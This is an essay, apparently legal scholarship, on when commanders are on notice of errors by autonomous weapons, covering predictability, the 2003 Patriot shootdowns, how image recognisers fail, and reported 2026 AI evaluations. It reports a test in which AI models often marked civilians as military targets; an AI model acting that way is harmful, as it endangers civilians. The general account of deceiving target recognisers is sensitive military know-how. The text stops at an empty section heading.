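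The report is also far more specific than the law requires. It identifies the likely victims, the error's frequency and the light in which it occurs, whereas the ICTY could accept a rumour that soldiers had been drinking. The report does not identify which truck the munition will hit, but the tribunal never required that detail. Under *Krnojelac*, the report gives notice of mistaken attacks on trucks but would not by itself give notice of disproportionate attacks on real military targets.

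When a munition is known to mistake trucks for armour at dusk, notice at first requires only that the commander ask whether the error can be avoided. If human gunners make the same mistake, perhaps more often, that would be a good reason to think that using the munition was reasonable, but a poor reason for not asking. The commander could find out whether the error depends on the type of truck or the weather, and could then move the search away from the road or wait for daylight. If the engineers provide good evidence that a software update has fixed the fault, a commander who then launches has made the inquiry that the law requires and should not be convicted merely for having known about the earlier error rate.

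Notice is less certain under a literal reading of Additional Protocol I, which requires that the information enabled the commander to conclude that the subordinate was going to commit a breach. A 4% error rate would not support that conclusion if there was only one truck in the area, but it might if there were fifty. However, the ICTY held that the article covers information that obliges a commander to inquire further. A court that followed the ICTY would find notice with either one truck or fifty if the risk was alarming enough.

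A commander probably has notice even if they did not read the report. *Čelebići* requires only that the information was "provided or available", which it was if the report was in the commander's inbox. This could be harsh on a commander who had a day to prepare and received the figure on page 200 of a technical annex. The judges said that a court must consider the superior's specific situation at the time, so a defence lawyer could argue that nobody in that position would have spotted the figure. The argument would be much weaker if the figure was in the summary. Under the Rome Statute, a commander who ignores a test report on a weapon they are about to use seems clearly to meet the "should have known" standard.

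The standards differ most when the report never leaves the testers' office. Under Additional Protocol I and the ICTY's statute, the commander would be acquitted for lack of information unless they had other alarming information, such as an operator's complaint about the munition's behaviour at dusk. The exception for deliberate ignorance would apply if the commander had asked the testers not to send their results, but not if the commander never thought to ask for them. A report on a shared military network is harder to classify. If commanders can open it and standing procedure requires them to check it before launch, a court could reasonably call it available. If they would first have to discover that it exists, the reasoning in *Blaškić* favours acquittal.

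Under the 2009 interpretation of the Rome Statute, the court would ask what the commander should have done to find out. If officers normally request test results before using a new weapon, and the testers would have supplied them, the commander should have known. If the testers had classified the result or left it out of everything they released, even a diligent commander would not have learned of it, and conviction would be hard to justify.

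An army could therefore reduce its commanders' exposure under the ICTY's test by keeping test reports in the procurement office, since the commanders would then lack notice of even a perfectly predictable fault. The officials responsible might be breaking military rules, but command responsibility would not apply to them because they are not the superiors of the person who launches the munition.

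## What it means for a weapon to be predictable

A commander who is told that a munition mistakes 4% of civilian trucks for armour at dusk can estimate how often it will make that error, but not which truck it will hit. Whether that makes the weapon predictable depends on what the word means, and diplomats, lawyers and engineers have used it in several senses. *Mystery Machines* (2020), a press release from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), referred to "significant ambiguity" about the term and announced a study to clarify it.

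### Consistency, actions and effects

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs its task under specified conditions. If a munition recognised 96 out of 100 armoured vehicles on a test range last month, it is technically predictable if it recognises 95 this month on the same range and in the same light, but not if it recognises only 60.

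Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate a system's actions and their effects in a real deployment. Holland Michel's example is an autonomous drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone never malfunctions, its users cannot know exactly what it will do, because they do not know what is in the tunnels. Every autonomous system is unpredictable in this sense to some degree.

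A weapon's actions and its effects can also differ in how predictable they are. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) describes a loitering weapon that attacks only when it detects a specific type of radar signal. Its users know what it will do when it finds one, but not which radar it will find or whether civilians will be nearby. With a naval mine in a strait that only warships use, the effects are easier to predict than the action. Nobody knows which ship will set it off or when, but the result will be a damaged warship.

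The ICRC instead distinguishes predictability in a narrow sense, which is knowing how a weapon works, from predictability in a broad sense, which is knowing the outcome. The narrow sense differs slightly from technical predictability, because testers can measure how consistently software performs without knowing how it works.

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines a system as predictable to the extent that people can work out, when they deploy it, how it will behave. Its "predictability problem" therefore includes correct outcomes as well as errors. If the munition attacks a real tank in a hospital courtyard, the software has worked properly, but the commander may have had no idea that this would happen.

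Predictability in each of these senses is a matter of degree. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat it as a spectrum. They also point out that hardware and software limit what even an erratic weapon can do. A munition with a small warhead and an hour's fuel cannot destroy a town 500 kilometres away. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference*, thinks the standard for "predictable enough" is likely to be subjective and to vary with military objectives.

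This vagueness matters more now that some governments want to make predictability a legal requirement. The lawyer Rain Liivoja has traced how the word changed from a technical description into a proposed standard for governing these weapons. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Liivoja sees value in the standard because it has a basis in existing humanitarian law and engineers can assess it. But it is open-ended, hard to set criteria for in advance, and overlaps with reliability, traceability and explainability. Liivoja concludes that a future treaty should spell out what predictability requires. The same advice applies to the 2015 argument, which never specified what commanders would be unable to predict.

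### Reliability, determinism, explanation and foreseeability

The ICRC defines reliability as how consistently a weapon functions as intended. A munition that attacks every cement mixer it detects is unreliable, because nobody intended it to, but anyone who knows about the fault can predict its behaviour very well. An anti-personnel mine can be reliable but hard to predict. It may explode every time something heavy enough presses on it, as its designers intended, but the people who laid it do not know whether a soldier or a farmer will set it off.

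A weapon can behave predictably and still cause terrible harm. Conroy argues that focusing on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes, because people meticulously planned some of the most shocking harms to civilians in current conflicts, using AI that did exactly what they asked. This is a good reason not to treat predictability as a substitute for lawfulness. But predictability remains just as relevant to notice, since a commander is most clearly on notice of a harm that everyone could foresee.

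A deterministic system always produces the same output from the same input. Software with frozen settings can be deterministic, which helps an investigator replay a strike. It helps the commander much less before launch, because the input includes every image the camera will record over the next hour. Nobody could forecast the strike, even with no randomness in the software, because a gust of wind could tilt the munition and bring a different vehicle into view first, which might change everything after that.

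People were already confusing determinism with foreseeability in 1960. That year, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that learning machines might develop strategies that baffled their programmers. Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, replied that a machine's conclusions are only the logical consequences of its instructions and data. Blanchard and colleagues mention the exchange as an early debate about predictability, but both men could be right, because Samuel was describing determinism and Wiener was describing the limits of human foresight.

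Random behaviour can be easy to forecast over many trials. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, partly because it can introduce "uncontrolled non-determinism". The word "uncontrolled" is important because a random element need not prevent engineers from forecasting how often a system will fail if they know how widely its behaviour varies and have limited that variation.

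A system is explainable if people can tell why it produced a particular result. People can often make good forecasts without an explanation. Doctors could predict that aspirin would relieve pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. An explanation is most useful when conditions change. Someone who knows that the software recognises armour by its turret can guess that it might misclassify a truck with a water tank on top, but someone who has only counted past errors can't. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that giving an opaque system authority over attacks could lead to mistaken attacks that nobody could have foreseen. That is plausible for individual attacks and for new kinds of error, but less so for an error that testers have already seen many times.

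Legal foreseeability depends on the person. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2025) cites the Rendulic rule, under which judges assess commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The rule comes from the trial of Field Marshal List and other German generals after the Second World War. A strike that a tester at the factory could predict could therefore be unforeseeable to the officer who launched the weapon.

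### Forecasting a strike and forecasting a rate

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a new research area that tries to anticipate indicators such as an AI system's performance and safety. Such a forecast might give the rate and kind of a munition's errors, for example that it will misidentify about one truck in twenty-five at dusk. It is usually far harder to forecast a particular act, such as the munition diving on the blue truck at the crossroads at 18:40.

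Commanders do not need to predict a particular act to have notice. Human Rights Watch was describing a problem with that kind of prediction when it argued in 2015 that autonomy would make it difficult to predict a weapon's next attack. In *Strugar*, the appeal judges relied on the general's knowledge of a risk that his forces would shell the Old Town, without asking whether he could have known which buildings they would hit. A commander can make inquiries and take precautions without knowing which building or truck is in danger. Knowing the specific target would matter mainly to someone trying to abort a strike in its last few seconds.

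*Krnojelac* requires some information about the kind of crime, however, so a failure rate alone is not enough. If three strikes in a hundred "go wrong", the failures might all be munitions that crash in empty fields. The commander would need to know that some of them were attacks on civilians, but would not need a number. A commander who receives a credible warning that the munition "sometimes goes for buses" knows the kind of error and has a rough idea that it is not a freak event.

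The same error rate can also describe very different weapons. A rate of 4% might mean that the munition has a 4% chance of misidentifying any truck it sees. Or it might mean that one truck in twenty-five in the test was a model that the munition always mistakes for armour, and that it identified the rest without error. In the second case, the munition would misidentify no trucks on a road without that model, but every truck in a depot full of them. A commander who knows only the average has notice of a risk to trucks but could badly misjudge its size. That notice should prompt the commander to ask the testers for more detail.

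Taddeo and colleagues argue that nobody can account for every source of error in an AI system, and that even an error-free system may do unwanted things that nobody could foresee when deploying it. This is a serious problem for anyone who must guarantee that a weapon will never attack unlawfully. Notice requires much less, because a commander who knows about one alarming kind of failure is on notice of that kind. The commander may still have no notice of a kind of failure that nobody has seen or suspected, and the 2015 argument is much stronger for such failures.

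Particular acts matter more under the law of attack. To judge proportionality, a commander needs some idea of what will be next to the target when the weapon strikes, and in Sari's view somebody must verify the actual object the weapon selects. A commander may learn little about either from a rate averaged over a month of missions. So a weapon could be too unpredictable for a commander to launch lawfully in a town, yet predictable enough to give the commander notice that it might kill civilians there.

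### Unguided shells

Gunners can predict roughly how a hundred unguided shells will scatter, even though they cannot say exactly where each one will land. A gun's firing tables give its probable error in range, which is the distance, long or short of the average point of impact, within which half of the shells should land. Suppose the probable error is 30 metres, the fire is centred on the target, and there is a row of houses 90 metres behind it. If the shells scatter in the usual bell-shaped pattern, about 2% will reach the houses or fly past them. A battery that fires a hundred shells should expect about two to go that far, and the chance that at least one will is nearly 90%. The battery's commander could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger, even though nobody could tell which shell would fall long.

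Wood defends autonomous weapons with a similar comparison. In the example, an attacker wants to destroy a city command centre where five to ten civilians work among the soldiers. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would pick out the soldiers by their uniforms, but would probably also shoot three to five civilians, because it is known to mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that if the bomb would be lawful, so is the drone, and that the attacker would have to choose the drone because it should kill fewer civilians. Wood's test is whether a weapon is "predictable enough for a particular mission".

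Wood does not discuss what this defence implies for command responsibility. An attacker who can forecast that the drone will shoot several cleaners and secretaries by mistake has ample notice of those deaths. Wood would say that the deaths are lawful incidental harm and that nobody has committed a crime. That may be right, but the attacker still had notice of them. Anyone who argues that commanders can predict these weapons well enough to use them lawfully will find it hard to argue that commanders could not have known about the risks.

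The comparison with shells is limited because a loitering munition's errors depend on what things look like. Shells scatter around the aim point, so the danger falls with distance and an officer can draw it on a map. A loitering munition might ignore a truck beside an enemy tank and hit another truck ten kilometres away that resembles a personnel carrier. To map this danger, an officer would need to know which civilian vehicles look like military ones and where they are, and in a war civilian traffic can change by the hour.

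Firing tables also stay useful for a long time, because a shell flies the same way over a school as over a field. An image recogniser's error rate can change with the scene, because of how developers build it, and with maintenance. In IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a 2016 talk, the ethicist Wendell Wallach noted that each software fix or new feature can alter a complex system's behaviour in ways that only more testing can reveal. Last year's error rate may therefore not apply to the current version. It could still be high enough to require an inquiry, but it would be poor evidence that the current version is safe.

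### Human soldiers

A battery commander who shells houses would normally be charged with direct responsibility, since firing the guns is the commander's own act. For notice, soldiers are a closer legal comparison to autonomous weapons than artillery is. Soldiers are not deterministic in any useful sense, nobody can inspect their reasoning, and their commanders rarely know which of them will commit a crime or when. Courts have still found commanders to be on notice from quite general information about their troops. If unpredictability in individual acts prevented notice, command responsibility would hardly ever apply to human subordinates.

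Commanders can draw on a lifetime of experience with people when they interpret information about soldiers. An officer who hears that a platoon has lost three friends and found a crate of brandy can foresee that its members might commit unlawful acts. An officer without technical training might see nothing alarming in a report that the enemy has started using a new camouflage pattern, or that a munition's software was trained mostly on pictures taken in summer. The ICRC also warns that image recognition systems make mistakes "that a human never would", so imagining what a tired or frightened soldier would do is little help in predicting them. Information about a machine may therefore have to be more explicit than information about soldiers before it gives a commander notice. For example, a warning that the weapon "may attack snow-covered buses" would be explicit enough, but a note about the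 training images might not be.

In another respect, a machine's behavior is easier to forecast than a soldier's. If a munition's settings are frozen, testers can run its software on ten thousand images, count the mistakes, and repeat the test after an incident. An army cannot put a platoon through ten thousand slightly different encounters with civilians to see how often it opens fire, and soldiers who know they are being tested would probably behave better than usual. Scherer's worry about weapons that learn in combat is harder to answer, because such a weapon may no longer behave like the one the testers examined. A long and brutal campaign can change soldiers too, but officers have a better idea of what it does to people than of how it would change such a weapon.

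### Unpredictable to the enemy

Commanders also have a good reason to want weapons that the enemy cannot predict. If enemy soldiers know a munition homes in on radar signals, they can switch off their radar when they hear it coming, or leave a cheap transmitter in a field as a decoy. If they know it recognises tanks by their outline, they can change the outline with netting and scrap metal. Liivoja lists the military value of unpredictability among the difficulties with making predictability a legal standard.

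A weapon can be unpredictable to the enemy and still predictable in important ways to its commander, because predictability depends on who has the information. Suppose a penalty taker decides to shoot left 60% of the time, choosing at random for each kick. Neither the kicker nor the goalkeeper can predict the next shot, but the kicker knows that the ball will go towards the goal and how often it will go left. An army could likewise randomise a munition's route and the timing of its search while keeping its search area, target profile and known error rate fixed. The enemy would not know where to expect it. The commander would not know the exact moment of attack either, but would know the area, target profile and error rate, which are what matter for notice.

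An army has good reason to classify the conditions in which its munition fails, since the enemy would exploit them. But if it restricts the test report so tightly that the commander never sees it, the weapon becomes unpredictable to its own side as well. An enemy can also deliberately make a forecast of the weapon's behavior out of date, for example by disguising military vehicles as the civilian trucks that the software has learned to ignore. The developers might then loosen the software's criteria for identifying targets.

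If both sides use autonomous systems, each side's systems may also react to the other's. Breaking Defense (2017) suggested that opposing AIs could form an increasingly unpredictable feedback loop, and compared this to chaos theory, which studies systems that can be practically impossible to forecast even when they follow fixed rules. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, told the magazine that the military had never had enough such systems networked together to see how they would interact. His remedy was the Pentagon's slow, cautious operational testing, which is meant to give an army confidence in what its own machines will do. But an army can rarely test its weapons against the enemy's actual software, so the error rates it measures in testing may be least trustworthy in the battles where both sides rely most on autonomy.

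## Why the behaviour of rule-based and learning weapons is hard to foresee

A rule-based weapon can be hard to predict, although it should be easier to predict than a learning one because someone wrote down what it does. Each rule is usually clear on its own, but many rules apply at once, and their inputs come from equipment and people the programmer knew little about.

### Combinations that nobody listed

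Suppose a weapon's response depends on twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether an object is descending, whether it answers a radio challenge and whether a launcher is switched on. These conditions can combine in 2^20 ways, or just over a million. Designers think through the likely combinations and test some of the others. The software will also respond to the rest, in whatever way its rules imply.

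A weapon may attack something that nobody meant it to attack even when every input looks ordinary and every rule works as written. For example, a ship's gun might be programmed to fire at objects above a certain speed and on a certain heading. The programmer was thinking of missiles, but the rule also covers a friendly jet flying home fast. Someone who knows the local air traffic could notice this in advance, without being an engineer, if they thought to ask what else flies like a missile.

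Crews add more combinations, because they act on what they believe the machine is doing. *Machine Failing* (2024) gives a naval example that involved no weapon. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker and ten sailors died. The US Navy at first blamed the crew, but investigators later pointed to problems with the navigation software. In its own review, the Navy criticised designers for tending to add automation "without considering the effect to operators" who trained on older equipment.

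### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was used to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

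In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado jet was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, its flight profile matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The criteria were very broad because they reflected the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

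The battery then challenged the jet through IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that sends a coded question to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The jet did not reply because its IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure of a kind the cockpit might not display. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired, killing the pilot and the navigator.

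Several other conditions had to coincide. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that the weapon chose its own targets.) The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF, which all coalition aircraft used. The return procedures did not take account of where the Patriots were. A working reply from the jet's encrypted IFF would have been enough to prevent the attack. A short delay would probably have been enough too, because the software was likely to reclassify the jet once its path changed.

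After this accident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. On 2 April, two batteries near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi missile. The track was false, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so switching the launchers to ready caused a launch. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed him.

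According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, US Central Command also found that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but did not explain how. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, whereas nobody at headquarters intended a launch in the second case, which makes it much closer to an attack by an autonomous weapon. The precaution that commanders took after the first accident helped make the second possible.

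### What people knew before the war

The general danger was foreseeable, even though nobody could have forecast that particular chain of interference, standby launchers and a misunderstood order. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly and that this was "not exactly a surprise", since many training exercises had shown the same problem. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

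Before Patriot entered service in 1984, studies that Hawley worked on found its automatic mode too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army first told units not to use that mode. After crews used it against Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on it, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and later operational tests produced some of the same kinds of incident. A member of the Army's investigating team told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. This is Hawley's own account of being right, but the Defense Science Board's findings on IFF independently support part of it.

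Warnings also came from closer to the battlefield. CBS-11 News (2004) reported that in the months before, friendly aircraft had shown up as incoming missiles on the radars of a Patriot unit in Jordan, and that nobody had alerted other crews. UPI (2003) described White's last e-mail home, in which he named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns.

Planners knew before the war roughly how much friendly air traffic there would be, so a simple calculation would also have shown them the danger. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, enough for even a very unlikely error to happen eventually. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. But only nine real ballistic missiles came towards the areas Patriot was defending, so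 two of its eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft.

These deaths show that a fault can be known for years without the weapon's operators learning of it. Because the victims were allied aircrew, the deaths do not show how a court would treat civilian deaths. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command's inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found no negligence. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

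Something similar happened at sea on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea that its crew had mistaken for Houthi missiles. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. People made the decision to fire, but they relied on failing equipment. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports the Navy's finding that both the IFF and the data link between ships and jets had been failing for weeks. The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF was not working. The Navy later found the IFF software problem across its fleet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Crew members could have listed most of the separate faults beforehand, but the fleet commander admitted having failed to assess the "total risk accumulated" in the strike group.

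### How a learned system draws its line

A learned system has no list of rules to check for gaps. In a very simple case, the munition's software might classify each vehicle by how angular its outline is and how hot its engine looks against the background, each scored on a scale from 0 to 10 that covers everything in the training images. An automatic procedure fits the software to images labelled "armour" or "civilian". It starts with arbitrary weights for the two measurements and repeatedly makes small adjustments to them until the answers stop improving.

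Say that it ends with this formula:

score = outline + heat − 10

The software converts the score into a probability that the vehicle is armour, using 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A score of zero gives 50%, so the decision boundary is the line on which outline and heat add up to 10. A tank with an outline of 8 and a heat of 7 scores 5, which gives 99%. A civilian truck carrying sheet metal might have an outline of 7 and a heat of 5, so it scores 2, which gives 88%. If the developers let the munition attack only at 95% or above, which requires a score of about 2.9, it will not attack the truck.

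A real image recogniser derives its own measurements from the pixels, combines them using millions of weights, and has a boundary too complicated to draw. In both cases, though, the training procedure places the boundary where it best separates the training images, and does nothing to ensure that the boundary is sensible elsewhere.

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. Suppose the training images were taken in summer. In winter the ground is colder, so every engine stands out by two more points. The truck now has a heat of 7 and a score of 4, which gives 98%, and the munition attacks it, although the software has not changed. Tanks score higher too, so a user who counted only successful hits would think the munition had improved. A commander who knew only the summer error rate probably could not have foreseen this error, but a developer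 who remembered when the photographs were taken could have, as could a tester who tried the software on a few trucks on a cold morning.

**Accidental cues** are harder to spot, because the weapon can pass its tests by using them. Armies photograph many of their tanks on dusty training grounds, while photographs of trucks come mostly from paved roads. The automatic procedure may then give weight to dust because it helps to separate the two sets of images. If the test photographs come from the same places, the error rate will look excellent, but in use the weapon could mistake a farmer's truck on a dirt track for a tank. In an old story, probably a legend, army researchers trained a network to find camouflaged tanks and discovered that it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Developers can look for such cues by changing the background of an image while leaving the vehicle alone,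 but they must first suspect that the background matters.

**Unfamiliar objects** can produce errors with very high confidence. A burning civilian bus might have an outline of 4 and a heat of 20, twice that of the hottest vehicle in the training images. Its score would be 14, and the software would give odds of more than a million to one that it is armour. Those odds are higher than the tank's, even though the training images included nothing like a burning bus. This happens because the score keeps rising with distance from the boundary, even in directions where there were no training images. Large networks often make confident errors on unfamiliar inputs too. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99.9% would protect the winter truck but not the bus. Developers could know about the tendency to make such errors, but they could not list every object that would trigger one.

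### Deception and measured results from 2026

An enemy can deliberately cause errors by cooling an engine, covering a turret or building a decoy, and one who has captured a working munition can test disguises until one succeeds. Errors measured on a test range are a poor guide to how often such deception will work, because the enemy chooses what to show the munition. A commander can be sure that the enemy will try to deceive the munition but may not know how. Disguises that hide tanks mostly make the munition miss, which does not directly harm civilians unless the developers respond by loosening its targeting criteria.

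Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published in September, gives some idea of how steeply performance can fall when the target looks different. In simulation, AI models wrote software to steer a small drone into a vehicle that the test had already marked for them. Each model made 60 launches in each of nine settings, and small details changed at random between launches. The results for the best model, Claude Opus 5, were:

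| Setting | Launches that hit |
|---|---|
| Parked, brightly coloured car | 80% |
| Same kind of car, moving at road speed | 47% |
| Moving, with varying speed and roadside clutter | 30% |
| Low-contrast colour | 8% |
| Camouflage, evasion or decoys | No model hit consistently |

The test measured how well the models wrote guidance code, not how well they recognised targets themselves, and it used a simulated road rather than a battlefield. The drone did not have to tell a tank from a truck, so a miss in this test does not represent an attack on a civilian. Still, a developer who had tried the code only on the bright parked car would have badly misjudged what it could do against a drab one.

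Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published on 17 November, included target selection in its tests. The company asked models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images, and found that they often targeted civilians. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that the evaluation covered 14 models from eight developers in three exercises, one of them with synthetic drone images, and that it did not assess real-world targeting accuracy. A model that marks a civilian may have misread the image, or it may have complied with a request to find people. Either possibility is alarming, but the test did not measure the error rate of a munition built to recognise armour.

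### Weapons that keep learning, and weapons that meet each other

Suppose that the munition's software adjusts the weights between attacks instead of keeping them fixed, and that it treats every vehicle it has attacked as a confirmed example of armour. If it hits a truck by mistake, that truck becomes a training example, and the boundary moves slightly towards other trucks, which makes another mistake more likely. The munition then no longer uses the formula that the testers reported on, even if their report was accurate.

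The behaviour of a weapon that keeps learning depends on its whole experience, including any errors in how it labels that experience. Engineers could track the changes by saving each new set of weights, running it on a fixed collection of test images, and returning to the old version if errors increased. This is feasible between missions, when the weapon is in the workshop or has a good data link. It is much less feasible during a mission in which the enemy is jamming the link, and by then the changed weapon may already be choosing targets. Scherer's worry about officers not knowing what a particular weapon has learned therefore seems justified for learning in combat, but much less so for updates that engineers test and release.

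Several weapons together can behave in ways that none of them would alone, even if their settings never change. Suppose two munitions search the same stretch of road in summer. The first correctly hits a tank, which catches fire. The truck with the sheet metal has stopped nearby, and the fire raises its heat from 5 to 7, so the second munition attacks it. A test of either munition alone would not have shown this, because the heat came from a tank that the other munition had set on fire. With ten munitions, each of which may or may not have struck by a given moment, there are 1,024 possible combinations, without counting the different places where the strikes could have happened.

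Human crews have already produced a simple version of this. Two days after the Tornado's destruction, an American F-16 pilot in Iraq fired a missile at a Patriot battery and damaged its radar, believing that the radar had targeted the plane. Both the plane and the battery had systems for detecting threats. With software in control on both sides, the same thing could happen faster, and no pilot would be there to consider whether the radar might be friendly. Planners can foresee this kind of encounter, and they can test it in exercises when both systems are their own.

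### Errors that people can forecast or catch

Much of this is easier to foresee than it first appears. In the winter example, an engineer who expects engines to stand out by two more points can work out in July that the trucks in danger in January will be those with scores between about 0.9 and 2.9, and can look at their pictures. The same approach works on real systems when developers can name the change, as they often can with darkness, dust or snow, and can collect or simulate images of it. Anthropic's results also fell in a fairly orderly way from the easy setting to the hard ones, and someone who knew them would expect trouble with a drab vehicle.

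Patriot's record also supports this. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced something new. People who know when a system tends to fail can make useful forecasts, even if they can't foresee the details of each failure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to deception come from design, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The group wants suppliers to list representative training data and known failure modes before the military awards a contract, which would at least document the summer photographs.

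Software can also check whether an input resembles its training data, and hold fire if it does not. The simplest check would reject any vehicle with a measurement outside the range of the training images. It would stop the attack on the burning bus, whose heat of 20 is far above the maximum of 10, but not the attack on the winter truck, whose outline of 7 and heat of 7 are well within the range and very close to those of a real tank. More elaborate checks measure how far an image lies from the nearest training examples, or hold fire when several trained classifiers disagree. They catch more, but they have the same weakness, because the civilian vehicle most at risk is the one that looks most like a familiar target.

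Checking many vehicles at once may reveal a change from training that checking one would miss. For example, the average engine in the area may look two points hotter than in training, even though no single truck looks odd. But a munition that detects only four vehicles in an hour has little data to average. A sensitive check will also reject many real tanks, so soldiers may want engineers to relax it. Holding fire is at least the safe choice for a munition over a road, but on a ship under missile attack it could kill the crew.

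Missile defence is still easier in other ways. A ballistic missile is fast, follows a path largely determined by physics, and doesn't look much like a civilian vehicle. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight clear successes and one probable success, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports nine successes. The rules therefore worked well for recognising real missiles, but in the same month they also produced false detections.

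How predictable a rule-based weapon is depends largely on its surroundings. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thought a near-autonomous mode was reasonable there, where almost nothing else was flying and the alternative was nuclear war. The same logic was brittle lower down, among thousands of friendly aircraft. Rules written for one environment can fail in another, much as a learned system does, and designers can forecast a narrow weapon's behaviour well only while it operates in a similarly narrow range of conditions.

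### What AI developers said about reliability

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are at the opposite extreme from a missile-defence rule. They handle a huge range of tasks, and developers cannot list in advance everything they might meet. In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that such systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He defined these as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely, and allowed that they might one day prove critical for national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. By September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's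 models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

Amodei gave no error rates. His statement is somewhat credible because a company rarely tells a large customer that its product is not good enough for a job, though Anthropic also had ethical objections to the terms. It is weak evidence about the small, specialised recognisers that a loitering munition would more likely carry. Better scores on developers' usual tests would not settle the matter either. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that companies mostly evaluate models in controlled, static conditions, which reveal little about how they behave under the time pressure and chain of command of a military operation.

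OpenAI reached an agreement with the department the day after Amodei's statement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists directing autonomous weapons among the uses the company rules out, but makes no comparable claim about reliability. OpenAI relies on keeping its models in the cloud because, the company says, a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. The contract is narrower than the company's own rule, since it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. For other uses of AI in such weapons, it repeats the Pentagon's requirement of rigorous testing to ensure that they "perform as intended in realistic environments before deployment".

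## What testing can tell a commander about the risk

A test that finds a fault is fairly easy to interpret. If a munition dives on an empty bus at the test range, the testers report it, and a commander who reads the report has notice of that kind of error. A test that finds no fault is harder to interpret, because the munition may be safe, or the testers may not have tried it often enough, or in the right conditions, to see it fail.

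### What a clean record shows

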